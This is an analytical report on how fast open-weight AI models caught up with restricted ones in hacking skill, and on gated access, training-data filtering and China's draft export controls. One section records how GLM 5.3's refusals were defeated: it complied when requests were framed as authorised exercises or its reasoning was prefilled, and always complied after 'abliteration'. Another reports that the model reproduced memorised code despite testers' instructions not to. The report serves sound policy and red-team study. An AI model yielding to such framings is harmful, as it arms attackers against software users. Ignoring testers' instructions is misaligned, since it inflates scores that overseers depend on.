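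Both models lagged further on "The Last Ones", the simulated company network described earlier. GLM 5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months before it. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that was never among the best at cyber tasks. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task. But a real break-in is also a long task, so the larger lag may be the more relevant one.

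The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result for short-term progress. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also matched the model's cyber skills to those of Opus 4.6. Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026) reports that in September CAISI put GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, about four months behind the best American models.

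Lbath and colleagues measured the time from when any AI system first did a task unaided on real software to when someone first documented an open-weight model doing the same.

| What the estimate compares | Source | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 and V4-Pro on short cyber tasks | AISI | 4 and 5 |
| GLM 5.2 and V4-Pro on a simulated network | AISI | almost 7, and more than 7 |
| GLM 5.3 on CAISI's combined cyber benchmarks | Kumari | about 4 |
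| Open and closed models on twelve security benchmarks | Lbath and colleagues | about 8 |
| First "capable" discovery and validation of real flaws | Lbath and colleagues | 9.9 |
| First "expert" discovery and validation of real flaws | Lbath and colleagues | 13.7 |

The longest estimate, for expert work, shows why the figures differ so much. It starts in August 2025, with an agent that found flaws in Android apps, and ends in October 2026, with a study in which 94.5% of the flaws V4-Pro reported in a company's code were real. But V4-Pro had been available since about April 2026, by AISI's dates. If it could have done this work from the start, the lag was closer to eight months, and the other six passed before someone ran and published the test. Lbath and colleagues therefore call their delays upper bounds.

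Eight months could still be too short, because V4-Pro did not find those flaws by itself. It worked inside a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions and controls what it examines next. An attacker needs a good harness as well as a good model, and some security companies claim that the harness matters more. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that AISLE, a firm that sells AI security services, said its agents already outperformed Mythos in several tests. AISLE was describing its own product, and testers can easily make a small model look as good as a large one by giving it only the few dozen lines that contain a known flaw, since finding those lines among millions is much of the work.

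The restriction on Mythos Preview did not delay anyone doing simpler work. Lbath and colleagues date the start of capable vulnerability discovery with open-weight models to April 2026, when Google's Chrome team confirmed flaws reported by an agent running on Kimi K2.5. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview that same month. Attackers outside the programme still lacked Mythos Preview's skill at building complete exploits and finding flaws in heavily audited code.

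### GLM 5.3 and the end of the head start

Z.ai announced GLM 5.3 on 14 August and published its weights about two weeks later. On 29 September, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which says that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

Lbath and colleagues drew their main evidence from ExploitBench, a benchmark built on 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. GLM 5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). If the attempts were independent, two equally capable models would show a gap at least this large more than half the time. Lbath and colleagues also treat the two models as indistinguishable on this test.

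The weights came out about 20 weeks after Anthropic gave its first partners access to Mythos Preview. Those partners so had roughly enough time for the 19-week repair round in the game described earlier, and the organisations that joined in June had about half that time.

But GLM 5.3 had caught up with the restricted model of April, and vetted users had received Mythos 5 in June. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* gives Z.ai's own comparison of the two, which nobody had independently verified:

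| Test | GLM 5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: find a flaw and confirm that it is real | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: turn a flaw into a working attack | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks finished in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-development tasks finished in six hours | 130 | 247 |

The two models were level at finding flaws and far apart at exploiting them. Four more hours brought Mythos 5 another 66 tasks and GLM 5.3 only 25. (The ExploitBench scores are much higher than 12% and 14% probably because the benchmark also tracks partial progress towards an exploit, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* explains.)

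The gap was wide on longer attacks too. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM 5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once when Irregular tested it. That was the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model, but GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar test. Irregular also found that GLM 5.3 repeatedly reached correct answers by reproducing code from memory, even after testers had told it not to. Scores on public benchmarks may therefore overstate what the model can do with software it has never seen. AISI's figures could understate what the open-weight models can do, because the institute made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

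Gated access gives vetted defenders a rolling lead of a few months. That lead is more valuable when the restricted models improve quickly. In OpenAI's Linux search, the newer model built exploits for several times as many flaws as the older one, so being one model ahead can be valuable. If progress slowed, a four-month lead would be worth much less.

Some maintainers already act as though attackers have similar tools. Lbath and colleagues report that Linux maintainers now ask finders to treat any bug found with a language model as public. In October, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, within six weeks, and attempts to exploit it began before the embargo on disclosing it ended. The case fits the earlier signs that keeping an unpatched flaw secret now protects users for less time, though it does not prove that the attackers used AI.

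### Safeguards a user can remove

Z.ai spent the two weeks before the release testing the model with selected security partners. It also added filters for risky requests, trained the model to refuse malicious ones and planned to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users. However, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai published the model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify it. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model on other servers without the filters or identity check, and has only the trained refusals to overcome.

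Anthropic's researchers tested whether GLM 5.3's refusals could be bypassed. The model refused a plainly malicious request, but it complied 64% of the time when the researchers presented the request as an authorised exercise, and 92% of the time when they wrote the beginning of its reasoning for it. They then used "abliteration", which alters a model's weights to weaken its tendency to refuse. The altered model complied every time. On two benchmarks of harmful requests, its refusal rate fell from above 90% to about 3% and 2%, while its general scientific ability stayed broadly the same. Other developers had published altered versions within days of the launch, so an attacker would not need to know how abliteration works.

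Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells a closed alternative. But Irregular found that the model refused none of its offensive tasks, and AISI got past V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports a separate comparison by Scale AI, which sells this kind of testing. On 1,849 misuse prompts, the most permissive model, which was open-weight, gave a specific and harmful answer 44% of the time. Every leading closed model did so less than 16% of the time, and the best two less than 1%.

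Open-weight models are also cheap to run. AISI estimates that one long attempt at its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM 5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus attempt. The extra attempts help if the model fails by chance, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

Two of Anthropic's experiments show how little human time it can now take to build an exploit. In one, a researcher gave a smaller version of GLM 5.3 public information about two known flaws, one recently disclosed in Chrome. The model combined them into an exploit in eight hours. This cost $20.40 and took 20 minutes of the researcher's time. In the other, the full model spent a day finding unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and chained them into an exploit that could let a malicious web page read any file on a visitor's computer.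 The researcher spent less than an hour on this. Both researchers were specialists who knew what to ask for and could recognise a working result, so a beginner might need far longer.

The release ended the vetted users' head start over attackers, and it also reduced their head start over everyone else, because defenders whom no laboratory has vetted can download the same model. Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too, and it offered to audit selected projects. The volunteers behind the attachment library could run GLM 5.3 on rented computers without applying for access, and the hospital could search its own software for flaws without showing the code to an AI company.

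### What attackers have used so far

Security researchers have tied two large campaigns to particular AI models, and neither involved a restricted model. In the Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, five months before it restricted Mythos Preview, the attackers used the company's ordinary coding tool. According to Oathout and colleagues, the AI carried out roughly 80 to 90% of the work, and people made only a few of the decisions.

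The AI mainly added labour. If the group's own time had been the limit, doing only 10 to 20% of the work itself would have let it run five to ten times as many operations with the same people. That multiple is probably too high, because the decisions left to people may have been the slow and difficult ones, and the percentage is Anthropic's own estimate. It also doesn't show whether the AI could break into places the group could not have reached without it.

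Ding and Anderson report that in October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Getting such a model did not require permission from Anthropic or OpenAI. The number of countries is a poor measure of how much the model contributed, because a skilled group with conventional tools could also attack organisations in 14 countries.

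Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes newer cases involving suspected state groups, criminals after money and people with political motives. Anthropic judges AI's contribution to each attack by how much it increased the speed, scale and depth of the harm. The company argues that the danger from AI is greater across a whole attack than in exploit-writing alone. If that is right, gated access protects against only part of the problem. Restrictions on models like Mythos are strictest for exploits, but an ordinary model can often help a criminal sort stolen files or write a convincing e-mail.

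Saxe goes further in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, arguing that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, so a privately run agent that helps with many tasks could change it more than a better exploit-writer would. Running the agent privately matters because a developer can watch for attacks carried out through its own service. Anthropic could study the espionage campaign in detail because the agents ran on its models. When attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines, the developer sees nothing, and investigators have to work from traces left on the victims' systems.

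Saxe argues persuasively about what could happen, but there is little evidence yet of how often it does. Lbath and colleagues found no source that attributes a measurable share of intrusions to AI agents. In the American catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, 24 to 30% of each year's entries appeared on or before the day the flaw became public, and this share has not risen. Attacks that used stolen passwords or untraced flaws would not show up in the catalogue.

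There is just as little evidence about the restrictions themselves. Lbath and colleagues graded the support for 15 proposed defences, and rated the support for access controls on models as weak because nobody has measured their effect on misuse, not because they have been shown to fail. The controls may have kept attackers away from the strongest models, but the known cases fit equally well with attackers not needing those models because public ones could already do most of what they wanted.

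### Training a model without the skill

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over how people use the model but can still choose what it learns. In October, Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the data for Kimi K3.1 Pro and from the practice environments where the model learned by trial and reward, but kept general coding skills. The Indian Express reported that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Nobody had independently verified the result.

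The filtered model kept almost nine-tenths of the unfiltered model's score, although its failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%. It still beat its predecessor, so general progress more than made up for the missing data.

One would expect a small drop if hacking relies mostly on ordinary programming skill. Writing a safe version of the attachment library requires knowing why the program must check the size of the contents before copying them, and the same knowledge makes it possible to spot a missing check. Debugging and exploit development both involve running a program, seeing where it fails and trying again. A developer can delete every exploit tutorial from the training data without removing these skills.

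GLM 5.3, by contrast, suggests that specialised training matters for the hardest work. Z.ai built it on the same base model as GLM 5.2 and, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported, let it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. On an internal Anthropic test that requires taking control of a running program, GLM 5.3 succeeded on four of 100 tasks and GLM 5.2 on none. Z.ai changed other parts of the training too, so the practice may not explain the whole gain.

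Both results could be right if Moonshot's test was too easy to show the difference. The unfiltered model scored 90.5%, which is already close to the maximum. Z.ai's comparison with Mythos 5 shows that such a test can miss a large gap, since the models were level on CyberGym but almost 24 points apart on ExploitBench. Filtering might therefore reduce K3.1 Pro's performance much more on difficult exploits than on Moonshot's test. An outside laboratory could find out by running both versions on ExploitBench, but Moonshot would have to share the unfiltered one.

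Tencent took a similar approach with Hy4, which it released on 4 November. The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* reports that the company filtered out material on exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing, and limited the cybersecurity data to "defensive" content. But defenders use all three skills, for example when an analyst reverse-engineers malware to learn what it does. People with access to a restricted model can get that help from it instead, so the filter most disadvantages the defenders whom the gated programmes leave out.

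Filtering should be harder to undo than a refusal, because abliteration can only release a skill the model has already learned. To add a missing skill, an attacker could train the downloaded model on public exploit write-ups and practice tasks, much as Z.ai trained its own base model. This would be expensive because K3.1 Pro belongs to a class of models with about three trillion parameters, so a state could probably afford it but a small criminal group could not. Filtering therefore has a similar weakness to gated access, because it delays the least capable attackers most. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that filtering was "a good balance between cost and effectiveness", though no existing method removes the risk completely.

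Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If that frontier includes restricted models such as GPT-6 Cyber, Moonshot could publish a model as good as Mythos Preview and still meet its goal.

Alibaba went further and withheld the weights of its newest Qwen model. People can no longer download the full version, so Alibaba can filter requests and close accounts as Anthropic and OpenAI do, but defenders can't run the model privately. The decision also brings Alibaba paying customers who would otherwise have used the model for free, so it is hard to know how much security motivated it.

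### China's draft export controls

In October, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed a ban on exporting AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The draft would also ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malware, and restrict tools that help people find vulnerabilities. Language models that officials consider "world-leading" could face limits on their use abroad. The proposal was still open for public comment when Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro about a week later.

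Ding and Anderson present the companies' new caution as a response to this proposal. That may be true of Alibaba, which could withhold weights at the last moment. It cannot be the whole explanation for Moonshot, because a company has to filter its data before training, and training a model of this size takes far longer than a week. Moonshot may have known the proposal was coming or had its own reasons.

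The rules could extend vetted defenders' head start more than anything American laboratories can do themselves, because the strongest open-weight models in these tests all came from China. That depends largely on whether the final version treats publishing weights as an export. The rules would apply only to future models. People around the world already have copies of GLM 5.3, so attackers will keep at least that level of ability, and a developer in another country could publish something stronger.

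Charles Li, an analyst at the security company TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly views these capabilities as strategic assets. Chinese export controls would keep them from foreign defenders as well as foreign criminals, much as the American order in June cut off Anthropic's foreign users. The controls would not hinder hackers working for the Chinese state, who could use the strongest Chinese models at home.
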